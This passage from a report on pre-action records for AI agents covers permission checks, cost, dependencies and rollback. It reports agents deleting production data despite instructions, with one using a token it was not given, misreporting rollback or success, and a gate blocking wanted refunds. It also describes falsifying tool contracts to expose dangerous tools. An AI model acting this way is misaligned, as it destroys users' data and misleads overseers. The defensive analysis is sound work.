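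So the system has to check permission at the right moment. If the enforcement point checks and then acts, somebody can withdraw the approval in between. The remedy is to make the check and the action atomic, meaning that they form a single step that no other change can interrupt. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval service and a ticket service ran separately. A client that rechecked both before writing caught every approval withdrawn before the recheck but missed every one withdrawn after it. In another test, on three small systems, rechecking the resource just before the write let through nine of 12 unauthorized actions, while checks inside the write let through none.

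A service can't lock another company's approval system while it writes to its own database. Santos-Grueiro instead has the approval service issue a reservation, which is a permit that soon expires. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. A reservation stays usable until it expires, even if the approver changes her mind. But if it expires too soon, the service can't use it in time. With a 100-millisecond limit and 16 workers sharing one client program, almost no actions finished in time, because the client took about a third of a second to use each reservation. The tests used only simulated time to check what happens when approval is withdrawn before a reservation expires.

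An agent can also make its own record stale. Given two approved changes to the same ticket, all five models sent both in one message. The first change created a new version of the ticket, so the second change's approval, tied to the old version, no longer applied. LangChain on its own still made the second change in all five cases, and the added check refused it in all five. But such a check can be too strict. When it tied an approval to the whole ticket, it also refused changes because someone had edited a field the agent had never read.

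A record can be wrong even when every entry in it is current. Suppose an approver accepts a change to version 7 of a ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and she approves the change again, then withdraws the second approval but forgets to withdraw the first. A decision point that checks each condition separately will find a live approval (the first) and an approval that names the current version (the second). Both checks pass, although no live approval covers the current version. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to satisfy all the conditions. This failure appeared only in cases built to test for it.

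A standing rule, such as "pay matching invoices from listed suppliers up to €500", can authorize payments without a person approving each one, if the decision point applies the rule to the full details of each payment and issues a separate permit for it. The record then shows the rule and its author instead of an individual approver.

### EBL-Core, from request to payment

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these ideas in a specification called EBL-Core, published in September. Its worked example is a transfer of USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

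The process starts with a trusted intent, a structured statement of what an authorized person or system wants done. In this example, a treasury department wants to send at most 10,000 USDC from one account to a recipient, Alice, within a window of about 17 minutes. The agent's software must turn this intent into one final candidate action, in this case sending Alice 7,500 USDC with a fee of no more than 25. The software may choose a smaller amount than the intent allows, but it may not change the recipient or leave any detail that matters to be settled later.

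Two policies apply to the candidate. The root policy contains rules that day-to-day settings can't override. It limits the amount to 10,000, allows only USDC on one network and requires an active account with enough money. The operational policy contains rules that change more often and, in the example, lowers the limit to 9,000. Each policy also creates evidence obligations, which are facts that need proof. The root policy requires proof that Alice is on the list of approved recipients and that the balance is sufficient. The operational policy requires proof that enough people have approved.

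The decision point assigns each obligation one of five states: valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. It allows the action only if every obligation is valid. If two records disagree about whether Alice is on the list, it refuses, just as it would if there were no record, but the different labels help someone find the fault. If there are several faults, the decision point reports the first in a fixed order, so that any two correct implementations give the same reason.

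Next, the system writes the decision into an Execution Release Contract, which contains digests of the intent, the action, the evidence and the surrounding conditions, along with the policy versions, the time, the reasoning and a period of validity. It is the closest thing in EBL-Core to a completed pre-action record. The contract does not itself authorize the action, so an auditor can hold and check it but cannot use it to move money. A separate component verifies the contract and, if the decision was to allow the action, issues the permit, called an Execution Grant. A grant starts as "issued" and changes permanently to "consumed", "expired" or "revoked".

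The last step is redemption, when the enforcement point uses the grant to make the transfer. It checks that the action, evidence and conditions match the contract, that neither policy has a new version and that every obligation is still valid. If the recipient is now Bob, the digest is different and the grant can't be used. Wu and colleagues require the checks, the use of the grant and the transfer to happen as one atomic step, and state that rechecking first and then making the transfer separately doesn't comply.

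### Why the operational policy can only add duties

The operational policy can make the rules stricter but not looser. This follows from how EBL-Core combines the policies. An action needs permission from both, and if Q_K is the set of root obligations and Q_P the set of operational ones, the action must satisfy all of

Q = Q_K ∪ Q_P

A transfer of 9,500 USDC passes the root policy but fails the operational limit of 9,000. If someone raised the operational limit to 20,000, a transfer of 12,000 would still fail the root policy. Likewise, adding an obligation to Q_P makes Q larger or leaves it the same, and deleting one from Q_P doesn't touch Q_K. With the intent, evidence, conditions and time held fixed, and with Allow(K, P) as the set of actions permitted under root policy K and operational policy P:

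Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅)

Anything that passes both policies would also pass the root policy alone. This holds only if the operational policy cannot redefine a root obligation. If a team could redefine "sufficient balance" to include money expected next week, it would weaken the root policy without deleting anything. EBL-Core therefore also prohibits renaming or reinterpreting root obligations.

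The arrangement lets local teams adjust their own rules without a review of the basic ones each time. It doesn't protect against a bad root policy or against whoever can replace it. Any change to either policy cancels unused grants, even if the new version is stricter and would still allow the action.

EBL-Core's other conditions are just as strict. In the example, the contract records the account's balance and a version number for the ledger. If those must be identical at redemption, an unrelated deposit would make the record stale, even though it leaves more money for the transfer. On a busy account, many good payments would probably need a new decision. A designer could reduce the number of new decisions by requiring only that the balance be at least 7,525, but someone has to work out which details can safely be left out for each kind of action.

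### What the EBL-Core test covered

Wu and colleagues wrote a small working version in Python and tested it on variations of the transfer. In each of 34 static tests, they gave the program a prepared input, such as one with a missing approval or a changed recipient, and its decision and reason matched the expected ones. Another 15 checks, on altered contracts and on expired, revoked or already used grants, also gave the expected results.

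In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to redeem the same grant at once. Exactly one succeeded each time, and the test transfer happened once. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another tried to revoke it, and no transfer followed a revocation. These are the right failures to test for, given the danger of duplicate payments.

The tests cover only one type of transfer, and a single program kept the grants in its memory, using a lock to let one request through at a time. A real system would have to remember used grants after a crash, and it would usually send the payment to a bank whose records it can't lock. EBL-Core requires an atomic step in that case too but doesn't specify how to build one. A separate verifier repeated the decisions, but it shares some code with the program it checks and comes from the same team. All four authors work at a security company,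 Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, and nobody else appears to have implemented the specification.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their design. It can't tell whether the trusted intent reflects what the person wanted. If the treasury department's software picked the wrong Alice at the start, every later check would protect a payment to the wrong Alice. Evidence is "valid" if it meets the stated requirements, but it may still be false. The component that makes the transfer may not do what the grant describes. The design also can't stop an agent that finds another working token, as the agent at PocketOS did.

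## How are cost and dependencies established beforehand?

An action can have valid permission and still cost more than it is worth, or break something that the approver didn't know about. The cost and dependency fields of a record should bring this out before the action runs. Cost has three parts:

- Direct spending: what the action itself uses up, such as the price of a purchase or a bank fee.
- Expected loss: the damage if the action turns out to be wrong, weighted by the chance of that happening.
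- Cost of waiting: what the firm loses by delaying, such as a late fee or a missed discount.

Direct spending is the easiest part to look up, but it is a poor guide to irreversible actions. Deleting a production database costs nothing.

### Expected loss

A simple formula is

expected loss = p × (L − R)

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the damage if it is, and R is the amount the firm can expect to recover. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 2% of an agent's supplier payments are duplicates or go to the wrong account, and the firm gets back €1,200 of a mistaken €4,200 on average. The expected loss on each payment is 0.02 × (4,200 − 1,200) = €60. If a phone call to the supplier takes €10 of someone's time and catches nine errors in ten, it saves €54 on average and is worth making.

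Suppose the agent wants to delete a disk volume, which would save €100 in storage fees. If there is a 0.5% chance that the volume holds live data worth €200,000 with no backup, the expected loss is €1,000. A record of direct spending alone would make the deletion look much cheaper than the payment.

The agent's estimate of p is unreliable, because a mistaken agent will underestimate it. Instead of relying on that estimate, the decision point can calculate the value of p at which the action breaks even, which for this deletion is 100 / 200,000, or one in 2,000. Someone can then check for evidence that the agent misidentifies volumes less often than that. L is easier to check, because the platform can usually identify the target and what is stored on it.

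An average is also misleading if a single loss would ruin the firm. A company with €150,000 in the bank can't afford to lose €200,000, so it makes sense to cap L as well, whatever p is.

### The value of waiting

An agent can often find out more before deciding whether to take an irreversible action. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies the value of waiting in such cases, using the development of wild land as its example. Nobody can restore a wilderness once it has been built on, and the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. If people will know more about those benefits later, leaving the land alone for now has an extra value, called quasi-option value, because they can still choose either option then. This value exists even for someone who cares only about average outcomes and not about risk, and it can justify postponing a project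 whose expected benefits exceed its costs.

The same reasoning applies to a deletion. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a firm pays €20 a week to store an old archive, under a contract with 30 weeks left. Deleting it now would save €600. There is a 10% chance that some team still needs a file in it, and replacing that file would cost €5,000. The firm could instead spend a week asking every team first, and we assume, for simplicity, that their answers are always right.

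| Choice | Expected saving compared with keeping the archive |
|---|---|
| Delete now | 600 − 0.1 × 5,000 = €100 |
| Delete in a week without asking | 580 − 0.1 × 5,000 = €80 |
| Ask, then delete in a week if nobody needs it | 0.9 × 580 = €522 |
| Delete now, ask, and restore it free of charge if a team needs it | 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 20 = €542 |

Deleting now saves €100 on average, but asking first is worth €422 more. Waiting without asking is worse than deleting now, because the firm pays for another week and learns nothing. If the firm could undo the deletion, deleting immediately would be best. The OECD, in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis, likewise ties quasi-option value to uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

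Arrow and Fisher's result also depends on how the information arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that they assumed it would arrive over time, whether or not anyone developed the land. An agent may learn nothing by pausing, so any record that proposes a delay should specify what someone will check during it. Sometimes an agent can learn the answer only by acting. For example, a one-cent payment can show whether an account accepts money, which the firm might never find out by waiting.

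The cost of waiting then determines whether the check is worth making. In the archive example, asking would be better than deleting immediately even if the delay cost €480. For a payment that must arrive today to keep a contract, a one-day delay might cost more than the expected loss from paying immediately.

### Reserving a budget

Direct spending raises a different problem when several agents share a budget. Suppose the firm has €6,000 left in its daily limit and two agents propose payments at the same moment, one of €4,200 and one of €3,500. Either payment would fit within the limit, but together they would exceed it by €1,700.

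| Step | Without a reservation | With a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| The decision point checks the €4,200 payment | €6,000 available: allow | €6,000 available: allow and set aside €4,200 |
| It checks the €3,500 payment | €6,000 still available: allow | €1,800 available: refuse |
| The payments go out | €7,700 spent, €1,700 over the limit | €4,200 spent, €1,800 left |

Each check in the middle column is correct when the decision point makes it, but overspending still happens because the budget doesn't change until the money leaves.

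*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) sets out rules to prevent this. AADP is an Internet-Draft that specifies the messages between decision points and enforcement points. The decision point must reserve the money when it makes its decision, before it returns a permit, and it must never let simultaneous requests reserve more than the budget holds. If a firm runs several copies of the decision point, they must all use the same up-to-date balance, since two copies could otherwise each reserve the same €6,000.

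A payment may also draw on more than one budget, such as the agent's daily limit and a monthly limit for the supplier. Saha requires the decision point to check every budget before reserving from any of them. Otherwise, it might reserve €4,200 from the daily limit when the supplier's limit is already used up, tying up that money for a payment that will never happen.

If the enforcement point never reports the outcome of a payment, the decision point can't quietly return the money to the budget, because the payment may have gone out. But a faulty or malicious program could then use up the whole budget by collecting permits and never reporting. Saha therefore recommends a deadline on every permit that reserves money. When the deadline passes without a report, the decision point adds an expiry entry to its permanent log, cancels the permit and releases the reservation.

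This last rule seems risky for payments. If the enforcement point sends the money, then crashes and never reports, the reservation will be released at the deadline even though the firm has already spent the money. It would be safer to check with the bank before releasing the reservation. Saha's implementation, onedoor, has tests for the release rules, but they don't show how the rules work with a real bank. These rules are from the August 2026 draft, and Saha issued a revised version in September.

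AADP budgets can count things besides money. For example, an operator could allow an agent two deletions a day. That wouldn't make the first deletion safer, but it would limit the damage from an agent that repeats a mistake.

### Spending limits set before a run

An operator may also want to know the worst case for a single run before starting it. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove a limit on the number of attempts. In their design, an agent works on one step of a task, and a separate check that the agent can't alter accepts or rejects the result. If the check rejects it, the agent tries again, up to a declared maximum. When a step runs out of attempts, the run may go back and repair an earlier step, which restores the attempts for that step and for everything that follows from it. If m_v is the maximum number of attempts for step v, and R is the maximum number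 of repair rounds in the whole run, the total number of attempts A satisfies

A ≤ (R + 1) × Σ m_v

For a task with three steps, five attempts at each and two repair rounds, the limit is 3 × 15 = 45 attempts. All these numbers are in a settings file, so the operator can work out the limit without running anything.

The proof assumes that every attempt and check finishes. It also assumes that no step is left waiting for a person's approval, which excludes many runs that contain an irreversible action. R must be a single limit on repairs for the whole run. If each step had its own limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever, because each repair would restore the repairs the other step had used up.

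Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that if a run has a declared time limit W, the agent's own work stays within W and the whole run stays within W plus the time allowed for one check. Their released software allows a check to take as long as W, so a run with a 10-minute limit could take 20 minutes.

Neither of these results limits spending. To turn a maximum of 45 attempts into a spending limit, the operator must also cap the cost of each attempt and ensure the cap is enforced. With a cap of €2 per attempt, the run would cost at most €90. That limit covers only direct spending, not the damage from an action such as deleting a database, which an agent can do in one attempt.

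Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a declared limit may not be enforced. All 69 of their ready-made loops had a time limit, but the software checked it only between attempts. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds spent over 300 seconds on a single attempt, until an unrelated default setting stopped it. When they fixed this, they found that the limits were also unrealistic. Of the 69 loops, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, while real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds for one. Nobody had noticed because the demonstration program used for testing finished an attempt in about 0.4 seconds. They suggest asking of every limit which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. The same question is worth asking about any limit in a pre-action record.

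### Conditions the action relies on

A dependency can be a condition that has to hold before an action makes sense. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a shop's refund agent, which looks up order 4821, checks the returns policy and then tries to refund 127. The request is well formed and the order exists, but a monitor, a program that watches the agent's tool calls, requires the return status to be "received". The shop's data shows that the customer hasn't shipped the goods, so the monitor blocks the refund and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead. The paper doesn't report an experiment on this example.

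The monitor can catch the mistake because it records each established fact and its source. A customer's request establishes only that the customer wants a refund. The facts that justify the refund must come from the shop's own systems. The required steps must also happen in the right order. For example, if an exchange needs the customer's confirmation, the agent must get it before committing to the exchange.

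Barke and Murali describe three checks that developers can make before an agent runs at all:

- Each tool call should have sensible values. A refund should be more than zero and no more than the order total.
- Each value should come from somewhere. The order number should come from the customer or an earlier lookup, since a model may invent one.
- No sequence of steps should lead to a refund before the agent has established that the goods came back.

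These checks can also reveal that the agent has no way to verify a condition. For example, a shop might tell its agent to issue refunds for returned goods but give it no tool to check whether a parcel has arrived. The agent could still write "goods returned" in a record, but it would be guessing. The shop has to add that tool or leave refunds to a person.

If the record also gives the source of each condition, the enforcement point knows where to look when it rechecks them before acting.

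### Whatever relies on the target

The other kind of dependency is something that relies on what the action changes. A refund relies on the return of the goods, whereas at PocketOS the live application and the backups relied on the volume that the agent deleted. The deletion can succeed without them, so the agent has no reason to come across them while preparing the action, and someone has to look for them deliberately.

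The usual tool is a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each component to whatever it needs. An application points to its database, and the database points to a disk volume. To find out what a deletion would affect, software starts at the target and follows the arrows backwards. If the target is the volume, the software reaches the database, then the application, then a reporting program that reads the application's data. It has to continue until it finds nothing new, because the most serious effect may be several steps away.

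Some systems enforce some dependencies themselves. In a relational database, a developer can declare that every order must belong to a customer. The developer also chooses whether the database will block the deletion of a customer who still has orders or delete the orders too. An agent needs to check which rule applies before it tries to delete a customer.

Some infrastructure tools can preview changes before making them. With Terraform, a widely used program for managing cloud systems, engineers describe the servers, disks and networks they want in text files. Terraform compares these files with its record of what exists and produces a plan, which lists everything it would create, change or destroy. A decision point can read the plan and refuse the action if the plan contains an unexpected deletion. The plan is far better evidence than the agent's own description because it comes from the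 program that would make the changes.

But a plan has several blind spots:

- It covers only what Terraform manages. If a colleague set up a server by hand, or another team's script reads from the database every night, neither appears.
- It lists what Terraform would delete or change, which is different from what would stop working. Removing a network address might appear as one small deletion even though a customer's software connects to it.
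- It describes resources and not the value of their contents. A plan can show that a volume will go without showing that the volume holds the only copy of a firm's bookings.
- It leaves out some values that the cloud provider assigns only when the change happens.

A missing arrow in a dependency graph doesn't prove that nothing depends on the target. Usage logs can reveal some of the missing dependencies. If 14 programs connected to a database last month, something depends on it, even if the graph shows nothing. But logs can also miss a program that runs only once a year, such as one that prepares a tax return. For an irreversible deletion, the record should therefore show which sources were searched and how far back. If the search finds no dependencies, "none found" is a more accurate entry than "none".

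### Learning preconditions from documents and traces

Someone also has to write down what each tool requires and what it changes. That is manageable for one refund tool, but an agent may have hundreds of tools whose behaviour changes with each update. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses language models to write these declarations, called contracts, which list a tool's preconditions, its effects, a risk label and sometimes a cost.

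The model receives some combination of the tool's name, description, input and output format, documentation and execution traces. A trace records the state of the task before and after a call, so comparing the two shows what the tool changed. Software then replaces "event identifier" and similar phrases in the model's output with one standard term from a fixed vocabulary. It also rejects malformed output.

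Babu and Iyer tested this on 100 made-up tools for which they already had correct contracts. They scored the models' lists of preconditions and effects with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if a model misses correct entries or adds wrong ones. With documentation but no traces, the models averaged 1.00 for preconditions and 0.77 for effects. The documentation for a calendar search, for instance, mentioned a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event. With both documentation and traces, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 for preconditions and 0.98 for effects.

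They then used that model's contracts to decide which tool an agent should see at each step, in 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files:

| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks completed | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| One, chosen using the correct contracts | 99% | 2,532 |
| One, chosen using the learned contracts | 98% | 2,528 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and users typically pay per token. The averages cover four models. Babu and Iyer left out a fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, which failed almost every task even with the correct contracts.

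The results are more encouraging for choosing tools than for safety. Babu and Iyer simulated every tool call, so no tool could fail or do real damage. The traces came mostly from correct runs in the same benchmark and probably showed the same changes the tests required. In the tests without traces, the models gave the right risk label only about two-thirds of the time.

Preconditions are also hard to learn from successful runs. If a shop's agent has issued refunds only for returned goods, its traces don't show what happens when it refunds goods that weren't returned. Failed runs would be more informative, but with an irreversible action, each failure does real harm. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts for tools that send, delete or share things.

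### When the declarations are wrong

A decision point that relies on contracts can also make the wrong decision if the contracts are false. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026), a companion paper by the same two researchers, studies a gate that reads every tool's contract, works out the lowest-cost route to the user's goal and shows the agent only the next tool on that route. The agent can't call a dangerous tool that it can't see, even if an attacker has planted an instruction to do so. But an attacker who can alter the contracts can make the gate show the agent the dangerous tool. This could happen if, for example, a firm adds tools from an outside supplier.

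Iyer and Babu's attack succeeded a quarter of the time when they falsified only the risk label, but every time when they falsified the preconditions and effects together, because the dangerous tool then appeared to be the quickest way to reach the goal. An operator with limited time should therefore check a tool's stated preconditions and effects before its risk label.

Their reply is ContractGuard, which makes three checks:

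- It verifies that a trusted party signed the contract.
- It compares the preconditions, effects, risk label and authorization requirements with a trusted reference copy, and restores any that differ.
- After a tool runs, it compares the actual effects with the declared ones and keeps undeclared effects out of the information that the gate uses for later decisions.

Iyer and Babu tried every combination of alterations in their model, 256 for each of eight dangerous tools. Some combination succeeded against seven of the eight tools when only the first two checks were used, but none succeeded with all three. The eighth tool was a special case because the agent could legitimately obtain authorization to use it. During development, the search also exposed a hole in an earlier version of the second check. Tests with six commercially hosted models showed the same pattern, though these also used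 simulated tools.

Iyer and Babu acknowledge that ContractGuard offers no protection if an attacker can replace the reference copy or forge a trusted signature. The third check also comes too late for irreversible actions. If a tool unexpectedly sends an email, ContractGuard can stop the gate from relying on the result, but the email has already been sent. Iyer and Babu recommend adding a dry run, a restricted environment or a person's confirmation before such a tool runs.

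Honest mistakes are a problem too, because a signature shows who vouched for a contract, not whether it is correct. Suppose a firm used Contract2Tool to write its reference copies, and the copy for the refund tool omitted the condition that the goods must have been returned. ContractGuard would accept that contract. If a colleague later added the condition to the tool's contract but forgot to update the reference copy, ContractGuard would remove the condition.

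## What must the record say about rollback?

Checks on permission, cost and dependencies make harmful actions less likely, but some will still get through. The rollback field describes how to repair the damage. Someone has to fill it in before the action runs, because the action may destroy information needed for the repair.

"Restore from backup" is too vague for anyone to check. Suppose a shop's agent is about to overwrite the price list, a file that several employees edit. A usable entry has six parts:

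| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Saved state | A copy of the price list made at 14:02, stored where the agent can't alter it |
| Restoring steps | Put the old prices back on the 40 lines the agent changed and leave the other lines alone |
| Authority | The shop manager, or the agent using the access it already has |
| Time limit | 30 days, after which the storage system deletes the copy |
| What will stay lost | Money from sales made at the wrong prices in the meantime |
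| Proof | A trial restore on a test copy this morning, compared line by line |

An entry can fail on any one of these. At PocketOS, the backups the customer could reach were on the volume the agent deleted, and only Railway's staff had the authority to use the others. Waghmare and Sufi arrived at a similar list after testing several undo procedures. They argue that an undo command doesn't justify letting an agent act alone, and that a restore must protect any work done since the mistake.

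### Snapshots, inverse actions and compensation

The restoring steps can take several forms:

- **A snapshot** is a copy of the earlier state, which someone later writes back. It works even if nobody knows exactly what the agent changed, but it covers only what the system copied.
- **An inverse action** reverses one particular change and leaves everything else alone. It often needs a saved detail, such as the old price.
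- **Compensation** offsets the effect without restoring the earlier state, as when a customer cancels a flight and pays a fee.

Compensation in this sense comes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses long-lived transactions, which are database jobs that hold resources for a long time and delay shorter jobs. It proposes splitting a long job into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, so that other jobs can run in between. If a later transaction fails, however, the earlier ones have already taken effect, and other jobs may have used their results. The database therefore guarantees that either every transaction in the saga finishes or compensating transactions run to "amend a partial execution".

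Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to groups of AI agents. Each operation T₁, T₂ and so on has a compensating operation C₁, C₂ and so on. If operation Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed operations in reverse order:

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

Chang and Geng give the example of a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The agents book a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outbound flight. Suppose the cancellation fees are $20, $80 and $200. The traveller then has no bookings and $300 less than before. Chang and Geng describe the result as a return to the original state, but their entry for the flight is to cancel it "with applicable fees". A record should list those fees as losses that rollback will not recover.

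SagaLLM keeps the details needed for compensation outside the language model, because models lose track of earlier facts in long tasks. For the trip, these include confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and deadlines, prices, and which bookings depend on others. Most of this can go into the record before the agent books anything, but the system has to add the confirmation number as soon as the airline replies. If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the agent may have a booking that it can't identify and therefore can't cancel.

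Chang and Geng's experiments were planning puzzles. In one, a family had to coordinate airport pickups and a Thanksgiving dinner. When a flight was delayed, Claude 3.7 produced a schedule that left the oven unattended and allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive, although its instructions covered both. SagaLLM returned everyone to the last saved state and replanned, using small checking agents to track the constraints. No airline or hotel had to accept a cancellation, so the puzzle doesn't show that compensation would work with real bookings.

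STRATUS, a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services, has a dedicated undo agent. According to Kang, Cho and colleagues in *POLAR* (2026), it divides a repair into limited batches of actions, saves a checkpoint for each batch and keeps a list of its actions. A measure of severity then determines whether to keep the batch or have the undo agent reverse it. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) likens this to a rollback mechanism. Kang and colleagues object that people can inspect the rollback only after the actions have run. A pre-action record needs the undo steps before then, and a list of past actions is little help if one of them cannot be undone.

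### How a restore can erase later work

Restoring a snapshot can erase work that other people have done since it was taken. Suppose the agent changes the price list at 14:02 and a colleague adds 12 products at 15:00. At 16:00, the manager notices the agent's mistake and restores the copy saved before the agent's change. This removes the 12 products along with the wrong prices.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four small text files. After the agent's edit, a second writer changed a different paragraph, changed the same line or did nothing. They then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, and all four files gave the same results:

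| Later edit | Put back the whole copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Different paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

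A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. The software removes the changes between the saved copy and the agent's version, because the agent made them, and keeps the changes between the agent's version and the current file, because someone else made them. If the two sets of changes overlap, the software can't separate them and leaves the decision to a person.

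The same thing happened in SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its starting state, but the new row was gone. This restore would pass a test that only compared the result with the starting state. The proof in a record should therefore show that the restore removes the agent's change and keeps anything added afterwards.

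The safest undo in these experiments was a conditional inverse action. If the agent changes a price from 10 to 12, for example, the record can specify "set the price back to 10, but only if it is still 12". In the SQLite tests, this kind of instruction restored the old value when nothing else had changed, and it preserved later edits to other rows. When someone had since changed the same row, it did nothing, which kept the newer value and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

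These tests used artificial files and databases, and each edit finished before the next began. They don't show what happens if a colleague saves a change while the restore is running.

### Undo commands that work only sometimes

The Git and SQLite experiments covered six tools in 16 situations. Several undo commands worked in the ordinary case but failed when the circumstances changed slightly.

Moving a project back by one commit undoes an agent's Git commit only if that commit is still the latest. If a contributor has since added another, the same command removes the contributor's commit from the project's history and leaves the agent's in place. A record should therefore include the commit's identifier, and the software should check that this commit is still the latest before undoing it. When the researchers added such a check, the software did not run the undo, and the contributor's commit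 survived.

ROLLBACK, a command in the database language SQL, can reverse only changes that the database has not yet made final. The SQLite tool finalized each update before reporting back to the agent, so an agent that wrote "run ROLLBACK" in its record would have named a command that could not have worked with this tool.

Another set of tests closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. Each result is for two short drafts, tested twice:

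| Where the text was | Chromium and Firefox, tab reopened | Safari, tab reopened |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Full text returned | Empty |
| Plain text box, page saves every keystroke | Full text returned | Full text returned |
| Plain text box, page saved only the first edit | Full text returned | First edit returned |
| Rich-text editor, no saving | Empty | Empty |

Unsaved text was also lost in Chromium and Firefox when the researchers restarted the browsers instead of reopening the tab. The browsers ran under different setups, so the results don't prove that Safari is the cause. But "reopen the tab" is not a sufficient rollback entry unless someone has tested it with the same browser and kind of editor.

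Waghmare and Sufi chose all these cases to check particular claims about undoing, so their results can't show how often undo fails in general. But the results suggest that the proof in a record should come from a test under the conditions in which the action will run.

### POLAR's search for an undo

POLAR, published in October 2026, tries to work out the restoring steps before an agent acts. For each tool that can change something, a person, called the curator, writes down how its effects can be undone. There are five possible relations:

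| Relation | Meaning | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool undoes the change exactly | None among the airline tools | w |
| Bounded reversibility | The change can be undone while a stated condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another step offsets the change at a known cost | Changing flights and paying the price difference | w × (1 − loss) |
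| Irreversible consumption | The action uses up something nobody can replace | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| External side effect | Something leaves the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

Here w is the curator's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1, and the loss is a number the curator assigns to each type of cost. Cancelling and rebooking doesn't count as an exact inverse because the reservation number changes.

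When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches backwards from the most recent step and looks up the possible ways of undoing each one. It checks any conditions against the current database. If it finds a complete undo sequence π, the score of the sequence is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent wants to add a bag to a reservation and then change the flight. Adding the bag can be undone and scores 0.95. The flight change can only be compensated. The curator is 90% confident in that entry and has set the loss at 0.2, so the change scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. POLAR refuses the call because the whole sequence scores 0.72, below the threshold of 0.80. With a loss of 0.1, the flight change would score 0.81 and the call would go through.

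The score combines an undo's reliability with its cost, which an approver would want to see separately. A score of 0.72 could mean a reliable but expensive undo or a cheap one that may not work. Using the weakest step's score also ignores losses that add up. Ten steps that each score 0.81 still score 0.81 together, although the user may have to pay ten fees. POLAR adds up the losses, but it uses the total only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed.

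Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, retail and telecom domains of tau-squared-bench, the customer service benchmark. None of the six was a leading model by 2026. The average task reward, a measure of how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the eight were in the airline domain, where the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 0.351 to 0.462.

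The rewards of the two best models, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, fell in five of their six combinations. Qwen3.5-27B's reward fell from 0.660 to 0.541 in the airline domain and from 0.383 to 0.173 in retail. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, because it classed them as external side effects. Customers often want these actions, so an agent that can't perform them fails the task. Kang and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the losses, but they haven't established it.

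Reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so the results don't show how many of the refusals were right. Some of the averages are less reliable because they leave out runs that ended in an error, which made up more than half the runs for one model in retail.

A further test raises doubts about whether the search helped at all. It limited Qwen3-8B to exact inverses in the airline domain. The airline tools have none, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. The gain could therefore come just from stopping a weak agent from changing things.

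For a pre-action record, the undo sequence seems more useful than the score. A reviewer can read it, notice a missing fee and ask whether anyone has tried the steps. But the sequence is only a proposed repair, because POLAR doesn't simulate the state after the action or test the undo. If a curator forgets to list an external side effect, POLAR may approve a call that nobody can undo.

### Why the agent's word is not enough

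POLAR reads the current state from the database and the log of completed calls, not from the model. An agent's own assessment can be wrong, as a user of the coding platform Replit found in July 2025. The blog post *Remediation* summarizes the account that the user, Jason Lemkin, posted on social media. He had told the agent not to touch anything because of a code freeze, but it deleted his production database. It then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

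If an agent wrongly reports that an action can't be rolled back, the error can make the damage permanent. A user who believes the agent may stop looking for a backup and let it expire, or start rebuilding the database over data that was still recoverable. The same error before an action would make a reversible step look irreversible, which is less dangerous but could lead to a needless refusal.

The opposite error, recording a rollback that wouldn't work, is worse in a pre-action record. *Remediation* also describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, moving the files one by one to a folder that didn't exist, which destroyed them. It then saw that the old folder was empty and reported success. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it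 looked for the files in the missing folder. A rollback entry of "move the files back" would have looked sensible but been useless.

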